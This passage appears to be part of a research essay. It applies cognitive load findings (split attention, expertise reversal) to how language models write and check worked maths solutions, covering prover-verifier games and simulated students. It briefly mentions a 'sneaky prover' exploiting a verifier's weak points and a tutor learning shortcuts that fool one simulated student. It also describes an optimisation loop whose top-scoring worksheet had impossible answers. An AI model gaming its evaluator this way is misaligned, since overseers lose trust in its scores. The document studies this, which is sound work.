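Paul Ginns combined the early experiments in a 2006 meta-analysis. Integrated layouts raised learning by 0.78 standard deviations for complex material and by 0.28 for simple material, though the smaller gain could have been chance. *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2018) combined 58 comparisons, covering 2,426 participants, and found an average gain of 0.63 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with an integrated layout does better than about 74 per cent of students with a separated one.

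In *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024) say the split-attention effect tends to appear when the material is complex, when the learner knows little about it or has a small working memory, and when neither source makes sense alone. They also describe several recent studies that failed to find the effect, and their own experiment did not find it either. They gave 146 university students a text and picture about the kidney's filtering units, either separated or integrated, at one of two sizes on a screen. At both sizes, the layout made no reliable difference to what students remembered or understood, or to how much extraneous load they reported.

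When integration helps, reduced load may not be the reason. *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2020) reviewed 41 comparisons and found no compelling evidence that integrated layouts changed any measure of load. It suggests that a good layout may instead encourage people to connect the words with the picture.

In an eye-tracking experiment in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, people who studied separated text and pictures looked back and forth between them less often than people who studied an integrated version, but learned about as much. The researchers had already shown in a simpler task that people took longer to combine a picture with a text when the two were further apart. So some readers may respond to distance by looking back less, which would reduce their effort. This is a problem when checking a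 solution, because a reader who never compares two lines can't notice that a number has changed between them.

### When everything is text

Nearly all of this evidence is about words and pictures, whereas a model's solution to a maths problem is usually all text. The main exception is Chandler and Sweller's experiment with research reports, and another is Alexander Yeung's 1999 work on where to put the definitions of difficult words in a reading passage. Neither varied the distance between a number in a worked solution and the step that used it.

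Text probably also requires some form of this extra effort, since a reader has to find or remember an earlier definition just as they would an angle in a diagram. But the effect could differ because people read text in order, so they may still remember the earlier part, and because a good writer can repeat a number in half a line.

How much of a text the reader can see at once also matters. Jang, Schunn and Nokes (2011), in *Spatially Distributed Instructions Improve Learning Outcomes and Efficiency*, distinguish material that is spread out, with every part visible, from material that is stacked, with one part hiding another. As their title indicates, spreading it out worked better. A solution on one printed page is spread out, but a long chatbot answer on a phone is more like a stack, because the beginning has scrolled out of sight by the time the reader needs it.

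People complain about this when they read long reasoning traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in such traces struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model had corrected itself or branched off. One said that some steps "make abrupt jumps and lack tight connections to earlier statements". These are opinions, and the distance between related statements was only one of the ways the text was messy.

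### What distance costs a model

A language model doesn't scroll. At each word, a calculation called attention compares the current position with every earlier word and gives each one a weight, which determines how much that word contributes to what the model computes next. If $s_j$ is the score for how well word $j$ matches what the current position needs, its weight is

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

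where the sum runs over all the words so far. Suppose a verifier has reached the third line of the pencil solution, and 144 has a score of 5 while every other word has a score of 0. With 99 other words, 144 gets 60 per cent of the weight. With 9,999 others, it gets 1.5 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the distance to 144, so 144 loses weight only because the other words take a share of it. This is a simplification, because a real model makes many such calculations at once, can learn to give useful words much higher scores, and usually has scores that depend partly on position. But it shows why a long text should be harder for a model than a long gap between two related words.

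Experiments only partly agree. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) placed ten relevant items in inputs of about 32,000 tokens and varied the gaps between them. When models had to find table entries or relevant documents, performance fell as the gaps grew, sharply at first and then more slowly. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar result from Baker and colleagues (2024) for questions that require combining facts from several documents.

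Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) dispute this in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They gave models 18 documents, two of which held the facts needed for an answer. Moving those two apart within the same third of the input typically changed accuracy by no more than about 3 percentage points. Moving both to a different third sometimes changed it much more. On one set of questions, Ministral 8B was right 29.7 per cent of the time when both documents were in the first third and 18.7 per cent when both were in the middle third. With one in each, it was right 21.5 per cent of the time, close to its score with both in the middle. The model seems to fail when it overlooks either fact, however close together the two are.

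Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy on those questions by 5 to 11 points for facts in the last third. A cross-reference such as "(step 1)" might help a verifier in the same way. A model that reasoned at length before answering did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed.

Putting facts together can even coincide with the worst results. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, scattered ten facts through a very long text based on Balzac's novels. GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the beginning or end and none when they were clustered in the middle. Two of the other three models did well however the facts were spread. (Each pattern got only one quiz per model and prompt, so the details may not hold up.)

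The best current models lose little accuracy even in very long texts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash found a single fact in a million characters every time, and was right 93 per cent of the time when it had to combine two facts.

### A test closer to worked solutions

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models lists of simple arithmetic steps, such as "S7 = S6 − S4", in which each step uses earlier results. Accuracy was 23.85 percentage points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps back than when it could use only the latest result and one fixed starting number.

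This large fall in accuracy combines the effect of going further back with the effect of having to pick the right numbers. In the easier lists, every step combines the latest result with the same starting number, so the model hardly has to read which numbers to use. In the harder lists, the pair changes from step to step. In models that showed their working, most of the fall in correct steps had already happened when results could come from four steps back, and going back seven made it no worse. The models also had to work out the values themselves, whereas a verifier can read them on the page.

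Small models seem more sensitive to where a fact appears in a text. Tian and colleagues found that going from 7 to 14 billion parameters greatly reduced the tendency to overlook facts in the middle. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was less consistent than one with 70 billion when the position of the evidence changed. This may be because small models can attend to fewer things at once, a hypothesis proposed in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

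Increasing a model's size helps less with gaps between facts. In Tian and colleagues' table task, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved performance only slightly. Longer lists of sums also hurt the performance of models of very different sizes. Panda and colleagues list a model with 4 billion parameters and one with about a trillion among those whose performance dropped most.

A solution to the pencil problem is a few dozen words long, so even a small verifier should find the number 144 anywhere in it. Training against such a verifier gives the prover little incentive to put numbers near the steps that use them. The incentive might be stronger in traces of several thousand words, but a verifier could then reward moving a fact to the beginning or end of the text, which wouldn't necessarily put it closer to the step that uses it.

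### The pencil problem, taken apart and put back together

Here is a solution that separates the numbers from the steps:

- A = 6 boxes, B = 24 pencils per box, C = 5 pencils per pupil, D = 22 pupils, E = 2 clubs

1. Multiply A by B to get F, the pencils bought.
2. Multiply C by D to get G, the pencils given away.
3. Subtract G from F to get H, the pencils left.
4. Divide H by E to get J, each club's share.

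- F = 144, G = 110, H = 34, J = 17

And here is one that restates everything a step needs:

1. The school bought 6 boxes of 24 pencils, so it had 6 × 24 = 144 pencils.
2. It gave 5 pencils to each of 22 pupils, so it gave away 5 × 22 = 110 pencils.
3. It had 144 pencils (step 1) and gave away 110 (step 2), so 144 − 110 = 34 were left.
4. The 34 pencils left (step 3) went to 2 clubs equally, so each club got 34 ÷ 2 = 17.

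| Version | Words, numbers and letters | Numbers to look up before checking the sums | Inputs not explained on the line that uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 68 | 12 | 8 |
| Original four steps | 26 | 0 | 8 |
| Restated | 68 | 0 | 0 |

The separated version has no advantage for a beginner, because it is as long as the restated one and the reader has to look up three numbers for each sum. A reader of the original has to go back to the problem to see what 6 and 24 were, and to the first two lines to see what 144 and 110 were. The restated version saves them those searches, but it is more than two and a half times as long, and the repeated numbers are a burden to anyone who still remembers them. In four lines, the searches are so short that the original is probably better for most readers. If forty lines stood between 144 and the subtraction, restating it would clearly be worth the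 extra words.

Restating earlier results helps a learner more than a checker. Suppose the third step miscopied a number from the first and said, "It had 154 pencils (step 1) and gave away 110 (step 2), so 154 − 110 = 44 were left." The subtraction is correct and nothing in the line looks odd, so the reader has to compare the 154 with the first step to catch the error. The restatement was meant to save them that search. A cross-reference makes the comparison quicker, but only for readers who follow it.

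### Self-contained steps, tested on people

Philipp Schröppel of the University of Ulm built a system on much the same idea. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), he uses cognitive load theory to argue that ordinary reasoning traces make people keep track of facts, inferences and intermediate results at once. His system prompts a model to write steps that each contain everything needed to check them. Each step states its goal, premises and result, and labels show which earlier parts it depends on. The reader sees the steps as separate blocks and can click on a part to highlight what it depends on. The reader can also correct a single step, and the model then rewrites the rest.

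The system needs no extra training, only a prompt with one example. Schröppel compared it with ordinary step-by-step prompting on 1,319 primary-school problems:

| Model | Correct, self-contained steps (%) | Correct, ordinary steps (%) | Length, self-contained (tokens) | Length, ordinary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 95.9 | 95.3 | 1,089 | 345 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 94.3 | 94.1 | 1,115 | 301 |
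| Llama, 3 billion | 48.7 | 36.7 | 1,172 | 338 |

Solutions with self-contained steps were more than three times as long as ordinary ones. Some of the extra length is labels that readers don't see, but Schröppel notes that the reasoning was also wordier, because each step repeats context that ordinary solutions leave out. The two larger models solved about as many problems either way, while the smallest model's success rate was 12 percentage points higher with self-contained steps.

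With so many problems, that gain is very unlikely to be chance. It could mean that a small model benefits from having the numbers it needs close by, from writing more before it answers, or from a more detailed example in the prompt. The model was solving the problems, so the result doesn't show that a small verifier would judge such text more accurately.

Schröppel then asked people to check solutions from the largest model. Of the 80 participants left after exclusions, 37 read solutions with self-contained steps and 43 read solutions with ordinary ones. Each saw two right and two wrong solutions and gave feedback on any they thought were wrong. The model then tried again.

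| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct first verdicts | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 0.36 | 0.60 |

People found the self-contained version reliably easier to use and more useful, but Schröppel tested these ratings only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction, as Schröppel did for the verdicts, would have left the result for usefulness uncertain. Trust hardly differed. Verdicts and corrections were worse with self-contained steps, but neither difference was statistically significant.

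The last row leaves out people who never recognised a wrong solution, and more of them had self-contained steps. Only 13 of the 37 people with self-contained steps caught at least one of their two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary steps. This difference could be chance, and the two groups read differently worded solutions, whose errors may not have been equally easy to spot. But it doesn't support the idea that self-contained steps help people find mistakes. If anything, people may have accepted each step because it made sense by itself, as they might accept the line with 154 pencils.

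Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the format. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also found a mismatch between preference and performance. Of the six formats tested, plain step-by-step text was best for verifying errors, but it wasn't the one people liked most. Schröppel didn't measure cognitive load, so we can't tell from the higher ratings for ease of use whether the steps reduced it. His participants also got the restated text, the separate blocks and the clickable references together. To find out whether restating numbers is worth the extra reading, researchers would have to vary only the restating, in solutions long enough for readers to have forgotten the numbers.

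## Does one text suit both beginners and experts?

Whether a restated number or an added reason is worth reading depends on what the reader already knows. A pupil who has never seen a problem about leftovers may need to be told why the third line of the pencil solution is a subtraction, but a shopkeeper who works out remaining stock every evening doesn't. Unless he skips the extra sentence, it may even hinder him, since experiments suggest that unneeded guidance can leave knowledgeable people worse off.

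### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps beginners stops helping, or does harm, as their knowledge grows. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, and they use "expert" loosely. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, applies the word to anyone fluent in one specific class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

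Beginners have no schema for the problem, so without guidance they have to search for a solution. Experts can rely on what they already know. If the text guides them anyway, they have to reconcile its guidance with their own knowledge, which uses working memory. The shopkeeper might think of 110 pencils as four boxes and 14 pencils, which leaves one full box and 10 loose pencils. To follow the written solution, he has to work out that this is the same as the 34 pencils it gives. This resembles the redundancy effect, except that one of the two versions is in the reader's head instead of on the page.

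Kalyuga and John Sweller tested this in 2004 with 42 Year 9 pupils at a girls' school in Sydney, who were learning to calculate distances in coordinate geometry. They used a pre-test to split the pupils into a more and a less knowledgeable half. Some pupils in each half then solved eight problems on their own, while the others got the same problems with full solutions to four of them. On the final test, the less knowledgeable pupils scored 1.20 standard deviations higher if they had been given the solutions, while the more knowledgeable pupils scored 0.36 standard deviations lower if they had.

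Kalyuga lists dozens of such comparisons, including these (a minus sign means that people did worse with more guidance):

| More guidance compared with less | Effect for beginners | Effect for more knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or solving problems (geometry, 2004) | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Worked examples or solving problems (programs for relay circuits, 2001) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Wiring diagram with or without explanations (finding faults, 1998) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
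| Definitions beside difficult words or in a glossary (1999) | 1.08 | −0.79 |

The same trainees took part in the wiring study before and after intensive training, so the change can't be due to a difference between two groups. The last row is Alexander Yeung's study of reading passages. Putting definitions next to the words, the standard remedy for split attention, helped secondary-school pupils, but university students understood the passage better when the definitions were placed elsewhere.

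### Does guidance harm experts or just stop helping?

A single experiment often isn't enough to answer this, because most experiments show a clear difference for beginners or for experts, but not for both. The more knowledgeable pupils in Sydney did worse with worked examples, but with only about ten of them in each group, the difference could easily have been chance. In the relay study, worked examples still helped a little after training.

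*One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support than from teaching with little, by 0.505 standard deviations. Students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less when given a lot of support, by 0.428 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average knowledgeable student given a lot of support does better than only about a third of similar students given little support.

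So on average, experts learn less with more guidance. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools, although most research on checkable text uses primary-school mathematics.

These studies measured learning, not checking. Unlike a learner, someone checking a solution can't safely skip a step they already know how to do, such as multiplying 6 by 24, because the error could be in any line. Extra lines therefore probably take an expert checker some time, but the studies don't show whether they also make the verdict less accurate.

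### When leaving things out helps

Writers can also give readers less guidance by leaving out the links between ideas. In the second of two experiments on science texts, McNamara and colleagues (*Are Good Texts Always Better*, 1996) wrote four versions of one text, varying how clearly neighbouring sentences connected and how clearly each part related to the overall topic. Readers who knew little about the subject did best with the most explicit text, while readers who knew a lot benefited from the least explicit one.

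But according to Kalyuga, the explicit text helped both beginners and knowledgeable readers answer questions about what it had stated. Knowledgeable readers gained from the sparse version only on tasks that required deeper understanding, such as solving problems and drawing inferences.

McNamara and her colleagues think that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers work out the missing links, which connects the text with what they already know. Beginners lack the knowledge to do this. Under cognitive load theory, the sparse text instead helps experts because it gives them less to process. If McNamara is right, experts should work harder on the sparse text, but if load theory is right, they should find it easier. Kalyuga points out that experts in similar experiments reported less load with the shorter explanations. That favours load theory, although those experiments used other materials,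 and people may not report useful thinking as load.

This result is also less secure than the broader expertise reversal effect. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) lists three patterns in the research by McNamara's group. Sometimes a more explicit text made no difference to deep understanding. Sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the less explicit text, while other readers did equally well with both. And sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the less explicit text and other readers with the more explicit one. Later research found that less explicit text helped only knowledgeable readers with weaker comprehension skills, while skilled readers did better with the explicit version.

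*Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, a preprint by McCarthy, Steinberg, McNamara and colleagues, found no overall effect of explicitness in preliminary analyses, although prior knowledge had a strong effect. Explicitness could still have helped some readers and hurt others, since the gains and losses could cancel out.

Gaps may be riskier for someone checking a solution. An expert who fills in a missing step will probably fill it in correctly, even if the writer got it wrong. If the pencil solution left out the 110, a confident reader might supply it without noticing that the writer had used 100.

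### One verifier, one kind of reader

The prover in a prover-verifier game learns to write for one verifier, so a twelve-year-old and an accountant would get the same text. The accountant might prefer the pencil solution as a single expression, but the prover would lose reward for writing it that way if the verifier had trouble without the intermediate sums written out.

Using a stronger verifier wouldn't necessarily produce good text for experts. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, they got solutions that were hard to read.

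But text written for a weak verifier doesn't have to slow experts down. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors were presumably experts in primary-school arithmetic by Kalyuga's narrow definition, and they checked solutions from later rounds faster than those from earlier ones. Nobody compared the final text with a shorter version of the same solutions, so it is unknown whether it contained more guidance than they needed. Guidroz and colleagues' trial of simplified text doesn't show how experts in other subjects would fare, because it excluded anyone with a background in the subject.

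Developers could train a prover against several verifiers and tell it which verifier each solution is for. They would then need to find out whether each reader is a beginner or an expert. Kalyuga notes that experts typically jump to an advanced stage of a solution and skip the steps before it, so a chatbot could ask a pupil what they would write first. A pupil who writes 6 × 24 probably needs the four steps, while one who writes (144 − 110) ÷ 2 probably doesn't.

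### Weak at everything or new to one subject?

A small model is worse than a large one at nearly every task, whereas a human beginner may be new to only one subject. A nurse who is learning statistics may calculate doses routinely but not know what a standard error is. If a verifier has trouble with both arithmetic and standard errors, training against it will favour solutions that spell out both. The nurse needs the explanation of the standard error but no longer needs the extra lines of arithmetic.

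But a small model is not equally weak at everything. Its training has exposed it to far more technical terms than most people have seen, and Roytburg and colleagues' better small checker did well on mathematics but little better than guessing on science. Its strengths and weaknesses also differ from the nurse's, so the text may explain the division at length yet leave "standard error" undefined.

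Human beginners also improve with practice. The trainees in the wiring study needed the explanations at first but did better without them after a few training sessions. A verifier scores each solution separately and doesn't get better at the subject along the way. If the nurse studies ten solutions, all ten may explain the standard error, although she needed the explanation only in the first two or three.

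### Predicting scores for an invented student

Developers could describe a reader to a stronger model and ask how well the text would work for that reader, instead of using a weak model as the reader. He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, tried this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They invented 120 eighth-grade students, each with a level from 1 to 5 in setting up systems of equations and another in solving them. GPT-3.5 read a student's levels, some teaching material and a test question, and estimated the chance that the student would answer correctly. The student's predicted score was the average of these estimates over all the questions.

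The researchers followed the design of the Sydney experiment, which used eight problems and gave some students the solutions to half of them. GPT-3.5 predicted that worked examples would help weaker students significantly more than practice would, but would make no significant difference to stronger ones. The Sydney pupils showed the same pattern, but this is the mild form of the effect, in which guidance stops helping. GPT-3.5 didn't predict the harm that the 2025 meta-analysis found.

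It also reproduced a finding from a 1994 experiment with 60 technical-school students. Varied problems had helped students who studied solutions but not those who had to solve the problems, presumably because the solvers had no working memory to spare.

He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training data probably included reports of these experiments. But their prompts didn't mention the studies, and they wrote new materials on a different topic, so the model is unlikely to have repeated the published results word for word. It could still have applied the rule, found in many books for teachers, that beginners need examples. A model that predicted high scores for every strong student would also show no difference between the two groups of strong students. A tougher test would be to predict the results of new experiments, especially surprising ones.

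The researchers then used the predictions as a reward. Over 19 rounds, GPT-4 wrote worksheets for a student at the lowest level in both skills, received the scores that GPT-3.5 predicted, and wrote new worksheets. The first worksheet had a predicted score of 20 out of 100, and a later one reached 87.

The paper prints the worksheet that scored 87. It has three problems, with hints that give the equations. In one, a zoo has 29 giraffes and zebras, and the number of giraffes is two more than three times the number of zebras. The equations are right, but they give 6.75 zebras. The other two problems lead to 6⅔ theatre seats and 10⅔ tulips. A real pupil who solved these problems correctly would probably think they had made a mistake. Another worksheet, with a predicted score of 34, has crows with four legs, but three of its four problems have whole-number answers. GPT-3.5 was predicting how much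 a worksheet would teach, and the high score it gave the first one evidently didn't depend on whether the problems made sense.

Teachers broadly agreed with the predictions. The researchers asked people with a teaching background to compare pairs from a set of ten worksheets, and used the answers of the 56 who passed an attention check. The teachers' preferences correlated with the predicted scores at 0.661, but with only ten worksheets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9. The teachers also sometimes saw no difference between worksheets whose predicted scores were quite different, mainly when those scores were between 60 and 90.

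No students used the worksheets, so nobody knows whether the predicted gains were real. He-Yueya and colleagues accept this and recommend such models only for rough early screening, not as a replacement for tests with students.

### Can a strong model play the beginner?

Before settling on predictions, He-Yueya and colleagues asked models to act as students. They told GPT-4 that it was initially ignorant and gave it the transcript of a teaching video on systems of equations, a few sentences at a time. After six sentences, when the video had named its two unknowns but had not yet set up an equation, GPT-4 could solve about 40 per cent of a 14-question quiz.

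Newer models have the same problem. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert knowledge shapes its behavior even when it plays a novice. The paper proposes that developers specify which concepts and strategies the simulated student may use and which misconceptions it has. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models do well on tasks even when told to play struggling students.

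In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils with set gaps in knowledge and misconceptions. They chose conversations in which the pupil had broken character at least once, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in general. Pupils who broke character usually knew too much. In a subtraction task, 66.9 per cent of the lapses involved knowledge or methods that the pupil wasn't supposed to have.

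They then put models back into situations where a simulated pupil had known too much. This is how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original pupils in these two tasks, broke character again:

| What the model saw before the teacher's question | Subtraction (%) | Science task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The earlier conversation, as part of its instructions | 90.0 | 47.1 |
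| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| A new version of the conversation, with its own replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

The model stayed in character best when it was given only the question. Anyone testing explanations on a simulated beginner could therefore overestimate how realistic it would be in a tutoring session if they tried only a few isolated questions. The exact rates are uncertain because other models judged most of the replies, and people agreed with those judgements on 81 per cent of a sample.

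More capable models generally broke character less often, so the most convincing simulated beginner may be a strong model, which is the opposite of the idea behind a weak verifier. But asking GPT-5.5 to reason harder didn't reduce these lapses, and in conversations it was associated with slightly more of them.

A model that can already solve the problem could approve a solution with a missing step while simulating a beginner, because it can fill in the step itself. Training a writer against such a reader would add another risk. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor trained on one simulated student can learn shortcuts that work only on that student, much as a sneaky prover learns the weak points of one verifier. A longer description of the student doesn't guarantee a more realistic simulation, and only a comparison with real learners shows how far off the simulation is.

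*StudentSim* (2026) takes a step in that direction by training each simulator on one real learner's records and testing it on other records from the same person. A second score measures whether the simulated student answers correctly after a tutor's guidance. A developer would want to reward that result, but it doesn't show that the real student would also have answered correctly. The paper leaves this to future studies in which real students receive the same guidance.

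### Worked examples in a prompt

Users sometimes give language models worked examples too, by putting a few solved problems in the prompt before the one the model has to solve. If weak models gained from this and strong ones didn't, that would look a lot like the expertise reversal effect.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found roughly this pattern. They tested models of many sizes on primary-school problems and harder competition problems, usually with eight worked examples or none. Examples clearly helped a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and two older models with 7 billion. The examples didn't help newer models, even one with only 1.5 billion parameters. On the harder problems, some strong models did slightly worse with examples than without, for almost every way of choosing them.

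Earlier tests overstated how useful examples were. The scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in a marked box, as instructed, and then kept writing. Correcting the scoring removed most of the benefit on primary-school problems. The examples had mainly taught the models how to present an answer.

The older 7-billion-parameter models gained from examples and the newer 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't, so size alone doesn't determine which models benefit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already learned the necessary ways of reasoning in training. The models would then resemble human learners in one respect, since the value of an example to a person also depends on what they already know.

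But the mechanism looks different, because guidance hinders human experts when they have to process it and reconcile it with their own knowledge, whereas strong models seem to ignore it. When the researchers replaced half the text of the examples with "XXX", accuracy hardly changed in most tests, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better. A person trying to make sense of such a page would probably find it very distracting. Where strong models did worse with examples, the cause may have been the longer prompt or the examples' simpler style, and the results don't point to an overloaded working memory.

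The experiments also measure different things. The model solves the new problem with the examples still in its context, and it retains nothing from them afterward because its weights don't change. This is closer to an open-book exam than to a test a week after the lesson.

If a recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that Kim and Lee used, no longer gains from worked examples in primary-school mathematics, it may already know such problems too well to serve as a verifier that stands in for a child meeting them for the first time.
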